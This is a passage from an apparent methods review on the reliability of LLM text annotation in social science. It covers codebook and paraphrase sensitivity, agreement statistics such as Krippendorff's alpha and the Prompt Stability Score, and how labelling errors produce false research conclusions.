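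This test is harsh, because a human coder would assume that such a codebook contained a printing error. It also provides little evidence about subtler changes, such as moving the boundary between a rally and a march, and the models are small or dated. But the ordinary scores show a similar pattern. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.67 with label names alone and 0.66 with the whole codebook. The codebook clearly helped only on reports of political violence in Pakistan, where the categories are harder to guess from their names, raising F1 from 0.45 to 0.55.

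Label names are part of the instructions, even if the researcher doesn't intend them to be. In the invented content moderation template, renaming RELEVANT as CENSORSHIP would leave every rule unchanged, but the model would probably apply the label to more complaints about governments and to fewer posts that welcome a ban. Replacing meaningful names with neutral codes may not solve the problem. According to *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models*, unusual labels made GPT-4 less likely to choose an answer because of its label but more likely to choose one because of its position in the list.

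Examples affected the model's labels more than definitions did. Mishra and colleagues kept the definitions shuffled and added the most similar human-labelled texts to the prompt. With the texts' original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 under the shuffled scheme was about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset, when the team relabelled the texts to match the shuffled definitions.

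With the codebook in its normal order, adding examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.55 to 0.77. A simple program that copies the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using the definitions, achieved about nine-tenths of that gain. The gain therefore mostly reflects how earlier coders labelled similar texts.

In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) found that fuller codebooks raised F1 when models coded political events, but the models' answers were inconsistent when the team changed the order of the codebook, the label names or the pairing of labels with definitions. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) also found that a model's existing concepts make its decisions "sticky", but they warn that models will confidently apply an incorrect definition if the prompt contains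 one. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model to follow a good definition or ignore a bad one.

### Why advice from one task fails on another

Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2024), in *Prompt Selection Matters*, wrote five prompts for each of seven tasks and ran them on GPT-3.5. The simple prompt named the categories in a sentence or two. The second added explanations of the categories, and the remaining three combined those explanations with examples, a persona or a request for reasoning. These are the best and worst of the five on each task, with their F1 scores:

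| Task | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech in tweets | Reasoning, 0.652 | Simple, 0.570 |
| Emotion in tweets | Persona, 0.797 | Examples, 0.769 |
| Sentiment in English tweets | Examples, 0.706 | Simple, 0.605 |
| Offensive language in tweets | Persona, 0.806 | Simple, 0.714 |
| Sentiment in tweets in eight languages | Explanations, 0.684 | Persona, 0.655 |
| Political leaning of news articles | Simple, 0.528 | Persona, 0.471 |
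| Political leaning of Reddit posts | Reasoning, 0.739 | Persona, 0.707 |

Each of the five prompts ranks first on at least one task, and the persona prompt ranks last on three. Some of these wins are probably luck, since the confidence intervals for emotion overlap. Others have little to do with the feature the prompt is named after. The persona prompt scored 0.806 on offensive language, but the same explanations without a persona scored 0.801, so nearly all of the gain over the simple prompt came from the explanations.

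Advice about prompt content does not generalize well across tasks, mainly because models already have their own concepts. A definition helps when the researcher's concept is unfamiliar, like level-k, or differs from common usage, as with abortion bills, but it has nothing to correct when the model's concept already matches the researcher's. Researchers can't tell from the name of a task whether the concepts match. "Promise" looked like a concept that any model would know, but the examples in the prompt still made a large difference.

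How much examples help also depends on the rest of the prompt. In the voting game, adding examples raised GPT 5.4's agreement by 37 points when the prompt had only one line on the categories, but by under 3 points when it already had the full codebook. Two researchers using different prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether examples are worth including.

A prompt comparison on a well-known public dataset may understate how much the prompt will matter for new texts, because the model may have already seen the dataset. GPT-3.5's F1 on the hate speech task was between 0.57 and 0.65 on the standard test set, but between 0.76 and 0.79 on the tweets that the dataset's creators had set aside for training. The choice of prompt also made much less difference on those tweets. Abraham and colleagues think the model had already seen them, though they can't prove it.

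Çelebi and Penczynski's simpler explanation is that prompts seem fragile mainly when they contain too little information or the model is too small. Their results for GPT 5.4 support this, and it would account for many of the problems with the 2023 models. It fits less well with Llama 3.1, which did far worse on the climate task with a persona, even though it had 70 billion parameters and was given a codebook and examples. However, that model dates from July 2024, and McLaren and colleagues ran it in a compressed form. Çelebi and Penczynski concede that their study was a best case, because its codebooks were unusually thorough and its messages were short and written under fixed rules.

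Personas and similar tricks probably matter less with each generation of models, but definitions will probably still matter. A stronger model may follow a researcher's conventions more often without being told them, but some conventions are arbitrary, and it can't be relied on to follow those unprompted.

### Better prompts and merely different ones

When a new prompt scores higher than the old one, the gap may be noise. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8–12% of labels changed between runs of an identical prompt. They therefore compare prompts with McNemar's test, which ignores every text that both prompts get right or both get wrong. If only the first prompt is right on b texts and only the second on c texts, the test statistic is

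(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose one prompt is three percentage points more accurate than another on 1,000 posts. If only the first prompt is right on 45 posts and only the second is right on 15, the statistic is 900 / 60 = 15, and a gap like that would arise by chance about once in 10,000 comparisons. If the counts are 165 and 135, the gap is still three points, but the statistic is 900 / 300 = 3, and a gap like that would arise by chance about once in twelve comparisons. The second case gives little reason to prefer either prompt, even though they disagree about 300 posts.

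Two prompts can also have the same F1 and still give different answers to the research question, just as two runs of one prompt can. One prompt may lead the model to label too few posts as RELEVANT, and the other too many. Reporting the share of each label next to F1 would show this, and it would also have shown the sudden increase in film reviews that ChatGPT labelled neutral.

In all these comparisons, "better" means closer to a particular set of gold labels. The note on abortion bills improved the prompt for anyone who wants to follow that codebook. But it might have made the prompt worse for a study of health policy, because the researcher may well want to count abortion bills under health. Similarly, if a researcher reverses decision rule 2 in the invented template, so that a complaint about one banned user no longer counts as RELEVANT, agreement with the old gold labels will fall. This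 isn't evidence against the new rule, because it defines a different concept and needs its own gold labels.

Some additions raise the score by supplying part of the answer. In a second task in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, models sorted survey answers into emotional and neutral ones, and one version of the prompt encouraged them to approximate the mix of labels the researchers expected. This may well help on a sample that has the expected mix. But in a study of whether voters became more emotional between two elections, such an instruction could pull both estimates towards the same number and hide the change.

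Examples can override definitions, so a researcher who revises one has to revise the other. If the template with the reversed rule still contained an old example that labelled a complaint about a single ban as RELEVANT, the model might keep applying the old rule. An accuracy check against the old gold labels would count the resulting labels as correct.

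## Agreement between prompts that mean the same

A paraphrase is a rewording meant to leave the instructions unchanged, such as replacing "Decide whether the post below concerns content moderation" with "Decide whether this post deals with content moderation". Changes in the labels are unsurprising when a prompt gains a new definition or example, because these give the model information. If the labels also change after a paraphrase, part of the result comes from wording that the researcher probably chose without much thought and could not defend as better than the alternative.

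### Why a small rewording can flip a label

The model's score for each token depends on every word of the prompt, so even a faithful paraphrase shifts the scores a little. The shift changes the label only when two labels are nearly tied. For the post about the suspended brother, RELEVANT scored 1 higher than NOT_RELEVANT, which gave it a probability of 73%. If a paraphrase moved the gap by 1.5 in favour of NOT_RELEVANT, the probability of RELEVANT would fall to 38%, and at temperature 0 the label would flip. If the post about new hate speech rules started with a gap of 6, the same shift would lower the probability of RELEVANT from 99.8% to 98.9%, and the label would stay the same.

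Prompts that mean the same can produce different labels even at a low temperature. Each prompt can give the same labels on every run, but those labels can still differ between prompts. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models ranked 20 genes from a table of gene activity. With some models, rerunning either of two similar prompts gave very similar lists, but the lists from the two prompts differed substantially.

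Several studies support, only indirectly, the idea that answers flip mostly when the top two are nearly tied. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), six models answered French test items before and after small changes to the text. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the two most probable answers had been closest in probability. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that handle both images and text, after researchers added irrelevant text to the input. Neither study reworded the instructions. An earlier study of reworded prompts, summarised in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), found that more confident answers were more stable.

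*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) gives the example of an article about Oregon's list of health care priorities that falls on the boundary between categories. Experts had labelled it an "interesting hypothesis". Li asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, about each of three categories separately and rescaled the answers to add up to 1. The model gave 0.326 to an interesting hypothesis and 0.337 each to a technical advance and a new finding. These values are so close that almost any change of wording could alter which category comes first.

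The number of flips therefore depends on the texts as well as the prompt. A prompt will look sensitive to rewording on a collection full of borderline posts, but the same prompt may look stable on posts that clearly do or don't concern moderation.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two paraphrases of the invented template label the same ten posts and disagree on two of them. The raw agreement is 80%. But two prompts that assigned labels at random would also agree on some posts, and how many depends on how common each label is. Krippendorff's alpha, which content analysts have long used to compare human coders, corrects for this:

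α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 2 posts in 10, or 0.2. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random without replacement from all twenty labels, ten from each prompt.

If the prompts agree on four RELEVANT posts and four NOT_RELEVANT ones, the bag holds ten labels of each kind, and Dₑ is 10/19, or 0.53. If they agree on one RELEVANT post and seven NOT_RELEVANT ones, the bag holds four RELEVANT labels and sixteen NOT_RELEVANT ones, and Dₑ is 0.34.

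| | Balanced labels | RELEVANT is rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both prompts answer RELEVANT | 4 | 1 |
| Both prompts answer NOT_RELEVANT | 4 | 7 |
| The prompts disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The lower figure makes sense because, when RELEVANT is rare, the prompts agree on only one of the three posts that either marks RELEVANT, compared with four of six in the balanced case. Many social science categories are rare, so raw agreement will often make a prompt look more reliable than it is.

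With more than two prompts, Dₒ is the average disagreement across all pairs of prompts. On an ordered scale, the calculation can use the squared distance between two labels, so that the difference between a 3 and a 4 counts less than the difference between a 1 and a 10. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, and that a negative value means the disagreement is systematic. By convention, researchers often take an alpha of 0.8 as a sign of strong agreement.

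Alpha does not depend on which prompt gives which label. In the balanced case, one prompt might label both disputed posts RELEVANT, for totals of six and four relevant posts. Or each prompt might label one of them RELEVANT, for totals of five each. Alpha is 0.62 either way, but only the first pattern changes the share of RELEVANT posts the researcher would report.

Some studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa for two sets of labels or Fleiss' kappa for more than two. Both correct for chance agreement in much the same way.

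### The Prompt Stability Score

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) turn alpha into a routine test and provide a Python package for it. They treat prompts, or repeated runs of one prompt, like human coders labelling the same texts.

In the first part of the test, the researcher runs one prompt 30 times on the same texts (up to 500) and computes alpha across the runs. The package recalculates alpha after each run, which shows how soon it settles, and also compares each run with the previous one.

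The other part measures the effect of wording. PEGASUS, a separate language model, writes ten variants of the prompt. The annotating model applies each variant to the same texts, and alpha measures how far the labels agree. The researcher repeats this at 25 PEGASUS temperatures, from 0.1 to 5. Low temperatures tend to give close rewordings that a colleague might have written, while high ones give loose or even garbled rewordings. Barrie and colleagues therefore treat the high temperatures only as a stress test. The line specifying the output format stays the same in every variant, and the annotating model's temperature stays at 0.1.

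Barrie and colleagues tested six datasets with two tasks each and collected 3,144,022 labels, using GPT-3.5 for the main runs. They wrote their own prompts for the twelve tasks, so the results are not a check on the articles the datasets came from.

With an unchanged prompt, most tasks soon settled at high agreement. With reworded prompts, alpha in seven of the twelve tasks either fell quickly below 0.8 or swung widely while the paraphraser's temperature was still fairly low:

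| Texts | Tasks that held up | Tasks that became unstable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US senators' tweets | Author's party; populist language | |
| UK party manifestos | Left or right; position from 1 to 10 | |
| Profiles of US voters | Vote in 2020, from eight facts including party and ideology | Vote in 2020, from six facts without them |
| *New York Times* articles | | Tone of all articles; tone of short articles |
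| Tweets about Donald Trump | | For or against; for, against or neither |
| British survey answers | | Most important issue, six categories; the same, twelve categories |

Barrie and colleagues designed each pair so that one task would probably be harder than the other. They found that twelve overlapping issue categories give less stable labels than six, but in five of the six datasets both tasks were on the same side of the table. Something about the texts or the basic prompt probably affected stability more than the difference in difficulty did.

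The original prompts, printed in the paper's appendix, suggest a possible reason why the labels for the news articles changed. The prompt tells the model to label each article's sentiment "as positive or negative", but its fixed last line offers neutral as a third answer. A paraphrase of the first part could make that contradiction stronger or weaker, which might change the model's label for every article with a mild tone, though this is only a guess. The populism prompt never defines populist language, yet its labels stayed consistent. GPT-3.5 apparently applied a consistent idea of populism, which a political scientist may or may not accept.

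Rewording the instructions can't supply the information missing from the voter profiles. Without party or ideology, a profile contains only weak clues about how the person voted, and the prompt tells the model to guess if it doesn't know. This task was also the least stable when the prompt stayed the same.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to what a researcher would get today. In an appendix, Barrie and colleagues reran four of the weakest tasks on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Its labels were more stable on both news tasks and the three-way Trump task, but about as unstable as before on the short voter profiles. In another comparison on the manifestos, GPT-4o gave more stable labels than an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, whose agreement fell much faster as the paraphrases became looser. Better models seem to give more stable labels when the text contains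 an answer.

The test is cheap enough to run on current models. The whole GPT-3.5 analysis cost about $158, and a random 2% of the data, which cost about $3 to analyze, showed the same basic trends for most datasets.

### When the scoring causes the disagreement

Disagreement can also come from how the model formats its answer. In the British survey task, the prompt asked for a code number, such as 48 for coronavirus or 15 for Europe, but GPT-3.5 often failed to return just the number. A program that compares raw outputs would count "48" and "48 (Coronavirus)" as different labels, although the model made the same choice both times.

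To check for this, Barrie and colleagues removed every output that was not an integer in the required format, then trimmed the data so that each run or temperature setting had the same number of labels. Agreement on both survey tasks rose sharply. The filter barely changed agreement on the short voter profiles, where the model really was giving different answers.

Filtering is better for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, because it discards labels. If the model breaks the format mostly on hard texts, the remaining labels will agree more just because the hard texts are gone. Barrie and colleagues mention alternatives that keep the texts, such as structured output or code that extracts the number from a longer answer.

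Researchers who test models on exam-style questions have argued about the same problem for years. Sclar and co-authors helped start the debate in 2023 by changing only the formatting of prompts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that this moved accuracy on some tests by as much as 76 percentage points, though the results are for models of that time. Sclar and co-authors concluded that researchers should report results for a range of plausible formats, according to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026).

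Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six sets of test questions, with twelve prompt templates for each. On the multiple-choice questions, they first used log-likelihood scoring, a common method that selects the listed answer to which the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. This can go wrong if the model would have begun its response with "The answer is", because the probabilities of the bare letters may then mean very little. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's first-token probabilities can disagree with the answer it goes on to write.

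With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Hua and colleagues instead let the model write its answer and had a second model decide whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The two methods gave similar results on a set of mathematics problems, where the ordinary scoring program already accepted equivalent forms of an answer.

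This is strong evidence that careless scoring can create sensitivity to wording. It is weaker evidence that the answers are stable, because accuracy can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In samples that people checked by hand, the twelve templates' answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and on 52% in a set of very hard science questions. These figures may overstate agreement, since a switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a change. A researcher who needs the label of each text would find 73% worrying, although twelve templates give many chances for one to differ.

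Using a second model to read the answers also adds a second prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models in that role on 880 items with human labels. The models decided whether statements were true, which of two passages better answered a query and which of two responses was better, and they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. These tasks are effectively annotation, and the fixed answer options leave little room for parsing errors.

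Each model saw each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. The researchers measured the effect of wording as the difference between agreement across identical prompts and agreement across different wordings. If a model agreed with itself on 95% of items when the prompt stayed the same and on 88% when the wording changed, the wording would account for seven points. On all four tasks, rewording reduced agreement by more than repetition alone did. On two of them, the difference exceeded the threshold that Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for a practically important effect. Agreement fell most on the coherence ratings, by roughly three times as much as on the next task.

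They point out a weakness in the subtraction. If a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, rewording the prompt can't lower agreement much further, so the model can look insensitive to wording. They therefore don't interpret a model's results on a task if its agreement with itself there is below 0.90.

### Twenty wordings of one question

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes a simpler measure called Inter-Prompt Reliability. For every pair of prompts, Liu computes the share of texts that get the same label from both, then reports the average and spread across pairs. Liu wrote 20 prompts for each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational, and ran them at temperature 0 on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

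In the first task, the models sorted 500 questions by type of answer, such as a person, a location or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across the wordings, and Llama's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did worst with a prompt that began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting" and best with an instruction to examine the question's meaning and identify the expected type of answer. Most people would treat these as the same instruction, and both prompts list the same six types without defining any of them.

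The second task was to grade 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu concludes that the labels were much more stable in this task, because the model relies on facts it learned in training. That conclusion depends on how one measures agreement, and Liu's main measure for this task gives partial credit for labels that are close but not identical. If one prompt produced a label one step higher than another prompt did for every statement, the two would never produce the same label, but their agreement by this measure would be 0.80 on an evenly spaced scale.

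When Liu counted only identical labels, pairs of prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of the statements. On the question task, GPT-4o mini's average was 71%. By this count, the factual task was no more stable than the other one. Agreement varied little from one pair of prompts to the next. Liu doesn't correct for chance agreement, which makes it hard to compare tasks whose labels are distributed differently.

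Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, studied a single case much more closely. They gave a model descriptions of two clothing businesses, one selling children's clothes by subscription and the other sustainable clothes to young adults. They asked it which was more likely to succeed "from your viewpoint as an investor in this startup". They ran five wordings of the question 20 times each and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

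Replacing "likely" with "probable" changed the result by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Asking which business "has the greater likelihood of success" changed it by 16.5 points. Putting the phrase about the investor at the end of the sentence gave results that differed from those of the other four wordings by 8 to 28 points.

The results also varied widely when the wording stayed the same. In a separate test, Camuffo and colleagues repeated one prompt 100 times, and the probability of choosing the children's business ranged from 68% to 92%. Averaging 20 runs removes much of this variation, so the larger differences between wordings are probably real. But they don't show how many labels would change in a full dataset, because the experiment used only one pair of texts and a fall from 90% to 62% would not change the most probable answer.

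According to the paper's summary, "minor design choices" produced shifts of 12 to 85 points. The largest shifts came from having the model answer as an environmental activist instead of an investor or a founder, a change few people would call a paraphrase.

### The order of the options

A list puts categories in some order, even if they have no natural order. People favour options near the beginning or end of a list, so survey researchers often shuffle the options. Li did the same with the categories given to language models, using 816 biomedical abstracts that experts had sorted into new findings (79%), technical advances (13%) and interesting hypotheses (8%).

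Li first changed which letter stood for which category, then changed the order of the lines while each category kept its letter. Li also reversed the question, asking what was *not* the paper's main contribution. Depending on the edit, between 10.5% and 25.4% of the labels from Llama 3.1 8B changed. Fewer labels from the 405-billion-parameter version changed, but the average was still above 5%.

Li attributes this to the model processing text from left to right. It processes the third option with the first two already in context, but the first without the others, so an option's position can affect the answer. Models can also be biased toward particular letters. Camuffo and colleagues swapped the order of the two business descriptions and found that it had some effect in all three OpenAI models they tested.

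The reversed question is a less convincing test. Its options were pairs such as "New finding or New theory", so the model had to work out which two categories did not apply. A flip may show only that the model handles negation badly, and people also make mistakes with such questions.

Interesting hypotheses, the rarest category, generally had the highest flip rates. An overall flip rate of 5% would affect about 41 of the 816 abstracts, and the whole category contains only 62. A study of hypotheses could therefore be unreliable even when the overall flip rate is low.

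To find unreliable labels without asking an expert, Li proposes a score based on the separate questions about each category. If pᵢ is the rescaled probability of category i and there are k categories, then

R = Σᵢ pᵢ log(k pᵢ)

The score is 0 when all the categories are equally likely, as they almost were for the Oregon article, and about 0.7 when one of three categories has 90% and the others have 5% each. It shows which texts are most likely to get a different label when the prompt is reworded, but it requires one request per category for every text.

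Anyone who has the published template can test another order by moving a few lines.

### When a paraphrase changes the task

All these tests assume that the reworded prompts mean the same thing, but small edits can change the meaning. In the invented template, replacing "concerns content moderation" with "mentions content moderation" would include posts that mention it only in passing, while "is mainly about content moderation" would exclude some posts that the original includes. A model that followed each version correctly would therefore label some posts differently.

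*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) screened 108 pairs of original and reworded survey questions and excluded 19 from its main scores because the rewording changed the question's scope or strength, for example by replacing "citizens" with "everyone" or "should" with "necessary". In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a test question asked which two terms describe weather, and one answer option was "wind direction and amount of erosion". Human checkers rejected a paraphrase that described how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Although it kept the meaning, the question asked for two terms.

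Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their test, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made a model's correct answers look inconsistent. They now check automatically that both prompts allow the same answers, neither reverses the question, the vocabulary fits the task and the wordings are not near-copies. They concede that passing these checks does not prove that two prompts require the same judgement.

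Two prompts can score high on software measures of similarity in meaning and still produce different labels. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models evaluate AI-written text with an original prompt and four paraphrases of it. The paraphrases scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but agreement between the resulting labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.7. Labels did not agree more often when the prompts were more similar, though the similarity scores were so close together that a relationship would be hard to detect.

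The best way to check whether two prompts mean the same is to give both to people. Subasic and colleagues had ten experienced freelancers rate 650 items under the same reworded instructions that the models received, and Fleiss' kappa for the freelancers was 0.80. Earlier studies found that rewording instructions lowered agreement among human annotators by about 0.1. The models' agreement was 0.89 when they received an identical prompt again, but averaged only 0.40 across paraphrases. The human figure is uncertain because Krippendorff's alpha for the freelancers was 0.63, and the two statistics are usually close, but even 0.63 is well above the models' average.

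So the models reacted to differences that people mostly ignored, though some of these were real differences in meaning. One prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and its paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal notice might be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Annotators rated how far pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves some doubt.

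The same doubt applies to the Prompt Stability Score, since PEGASUS can change a prompt's meaning when paraphrasing it and nobody has to approve the output. Barrie and colleagues rely mainly on the low temperatures for that reason, and their package lets users inspect and edit the variants. They ask anyone who edits them to publish the edited list. Readers can then judge whether a low score reflects a model that is sensitive to wording or a paraphrase that changed the meaning.

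### Stable labels that are wrong

Agreement between prompts does not directly measure accuracy. As Bellibatlu and colleagues note, a model that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings for every item gets a perfect score on their measure. If a prompt and its paraphrases all labeled every post NOT_RELEVANT, their raw agreement would also be perfect, but alpha would be undefined because the expected disagreement would be zero.

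The accuracy of two prompts sets a lower limit on how often they agree. If each matches the gold labels on 90% of the posts, both must match them on at least 80%, so they agree on at least that share. If two prompts disagree often, at least one of them must therefore differ often from the gold labels. But high agreement doesn't show that either prompt is accurate, because both can make the same errors.

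Paraphrases are especially likely to share mistakes because they have the same content as the original. If the invented template had no decision rule about banned users, ten rewordings would also lack one. All ten might leave out complaints about suspensions and still have an alpha close to 1. Among the expert-labelled hypotheses in Li's study, labels that flipped were often more accurate after the flip than labels that stayed the same. For such papers, a label that never changed could mean that the model kept choosing the wrong category.

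Barrie and colleagues recommend testing stability before paying for gold labels. A low score is a reason to revise the prompt, the concept or the choice of model first. The researcher still needs gold labels after a high score.

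## From changed labels to changed findings

Suppose the researcher in the content moderation study wants to find out whether the share of posts about content moderation rose after the platform's rule change, and labels 500 posts from before the change and 500 from after it. In each set, 100 posts are about content moderation, so the true share stayed at 20%, but the researcher doesn't know this.

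With Prompt A, the full template, the model finds 90 of the 100 relevant posts in each period and wrongly marks 20 of the other 400 as RELEVANT, a false alarm rate of 5%. The researcher sees 22% of posts marked RELEVANT in both periods and correctly reports no change.

Prompt B is the same template without decision rule 1, under which a post that carries a warning but does not discuss it is NOT_RELEVANT. Few posts carried warnings before the rule change, so the missing decision rule does no harm at first. Afterwards, the platform attaches warnings to many more posts, and the model marks some of them RELEVANT. The model's false alarm rate rises to 12%, or 48 posts, in the second period.

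| | Before, either prompt | After, prompt A | After, prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant posts found, of 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms, of 400 | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| Share labelled RELEVANT | 22.0% | 22.0% | 27.6% |

With prompt B, the usual test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.04, below the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The researcher would report that talk about content moderation grew, although it didn't.

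The usual checks would probably not have caught this. Prompt B is 91% accurate, compared with 94% for prompt A. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that labelling errors can bias later estimates even when accuracy is above 90%. If the two prompts differ only in the 28 extra false alarms, Krippendorff's alpha between them is 0.92, which would normally count as strong agreement. An exact replication with prompt B would produce the same false result. But a reader of the published template might notice the missing rule, add it and rerun the study.

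### Errors that differ between groups

Prompt B misleads the researcher because its errors are more common in one period than in the other. Count each false alarm as +1 and each missed post as −1. The errors then add 10 posts to the total before the change, or 2 percentage points, and 38 posts after it, or 7.6 points. In a comparison of two groups,

estimated difference = true difference + (average error in group 2 − average error in group 1)

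which here is 0 + (7.6 − 2.0) = 5.6 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives the same result for a regression in which the model is slightly generous to one group and equally harsh to the other. With groups of equal size, the errors average zero across the whole dataset, but the estimated slope is still off by the full gap between the groups. An overall error rate, or even an overall check for bias, can therefore miss the problem.

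Errors that affect everyone equally do less harm to comparisons. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, systematic error in the predictor left the estimated slope unchanged, unlike random error. But the scores would still be wrong, and so would their average. The condition for an unbiased estimate is strict, as an example in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows. In a study of adverse events in patients' records, the model's error rate would have to be the same in the treatment and comparison groups, for short and long hospital stays, and for patients who did and did not have the event.

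When error rates are equal in both groups, labeling errors don't create a false difference, but they do shrink real ones. Prompt A finds 90% of relevant posts and wrongly marks 5% of the others as relevant, so any true difference shrinks to 85% of its size (0.90 minus 0.05). If the share of relevant posts had really risen from 20% to 26%, perfect labels would have given a p-value of about 0.02. Prompt A would have shown a rise from 22% to about 27%, with a p-value of about 0.06, and the researcher would have missed the change.

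### 2,361 hypotheses, each tested twice

Baumann and co-authors (2025) measured how often such mistakes happen with real texts. They use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. They assembled 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets that social scientists had already used. The texts include British party manifestos, answers to an election survey, jokes from Reddit, Gilardi and colleagues' tweets, and essays in which eleven-year-olds imagined their lives at 25.

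They ran 18 models on these tasks at temperature 0 and collected 13 million labels. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and 16 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each task had five to seven prompts, for a total of 199. Of these, 72 were paraphrases that OpenAI's o3 wrote and the researchers reviewed. The rest came from earlier studies or the original instructions to human coders.

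To generate hypotheses, the researchers split each dataset into two groups in different ways: by information about the author, such as gender or party, by the presence of a keyword, by the length of the text, or at random. One hypothesis was that tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely than other tweets to frame content moderation as a problem. They tested each of the 2,361 hypotheses with two logistic regressions, one on the human labels and one on the model's labels. If the conclusions differed, they counted the one from the human labels as correct.

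They distinguish four types of error. Types I and II are the false positives and missed effects of ordinary statistics, while S stands for sign and M for magnitude. The last two columns give the average rates for one of the best models and one of the worst:

| Error | Human labels | Model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type I | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% | 26% |
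| Type II | Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% | 59% |
| Type S | Significant difference | Significant, opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Type M | Significant difference | Significant, same direction, different size | Size off by 41% | Size off by 77% |

The type I rate is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels show no difference. The type II and type S rates are shares of those for which they do. Baumann and co-authors combine the three into a single figure:

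LLM hacking risk = (type I rate + type II rate + type S rate) / 2

This risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses without a true difference and one for hypotheses with one. It was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models, and the paper describes these figures as shares of hypotheses with incorrect conclusions. That description is roughly right for GPT-4o whatever the mix of hypotheses, because its error rates are fairly similar, about 26% when there is no difference and 36% when there is one. For Llama 3.2 1B the two rates are 26% and 75%, so its overall figure of 50% depends heavily on weighting both kinds of hypothesis equally.

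Assigning the labels completely at random gives a risk of 53%. By this measure, the smallest models were barely more useful than random labels.

### Better labels and false positives

Larger models had a lower overall risk, almost entirely because they produced fewer missed effects and fewer reversals. The type I rate was between 26% and 33% for all 18 models, and the best models did no better on it than some of the worst. Worse labels do not necessarily produce more false positives. Even random labels produced them for only 8% of the hypotheses. A very weak model's labels contain so little information that they seldom show any difference between groups, whereas a capable model's labels are consistent enough for its mistakes to reach significance too.

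Accuracy was also only a loose guide to the risk of a wrong conclusion. More accurate labels generally came with fewer wrong conclusions, and the risk usually exceeded 40% when F1 was below 0.5. However, the correlation between F1 and wrong conclusions ranged from almost zero to moderately strong, depending on the task. On the task of deciding whether a child's essay mentioned being a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt achieved an F1 of 0.93, weighted by category size, but still had a risk of 50%. On a task about the relevance of tweets by members of Congress, labels with an F1 of 0.96 had a risk of 16%.

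Baumann and co-authors also added random errors to the human labels until the labels had a given F1 score. For several models and tasks, the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than randomly corrupted labels with the same F1. This suggests that the model's errors were more common in one of the groups being compared, as with prompt B.

Results near the significance cutoff were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the model's labels produced a false positive in nearly 70% of cases. A researcher normally doesn't have the p-value from human labels, but wrong conclusions were also most common when the model's labels gave a p-value near 0.05. Some results with very small p-values were wrong too, so a highly significant result doesn't rule out labelling error.

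### Searching for the wrong answer

The figures so far apply to a researcher who picks a model and a prompt without looking at the result. Baumann and co-authors also calculated "feasibility", the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gives the wrong conclusion. Someone who tried every combination could have found a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a true difference. Where there was a true difference, they could have hidden it for 98.1% of the hypotheses and found a significant difference in the opposite direction for 68.3%.

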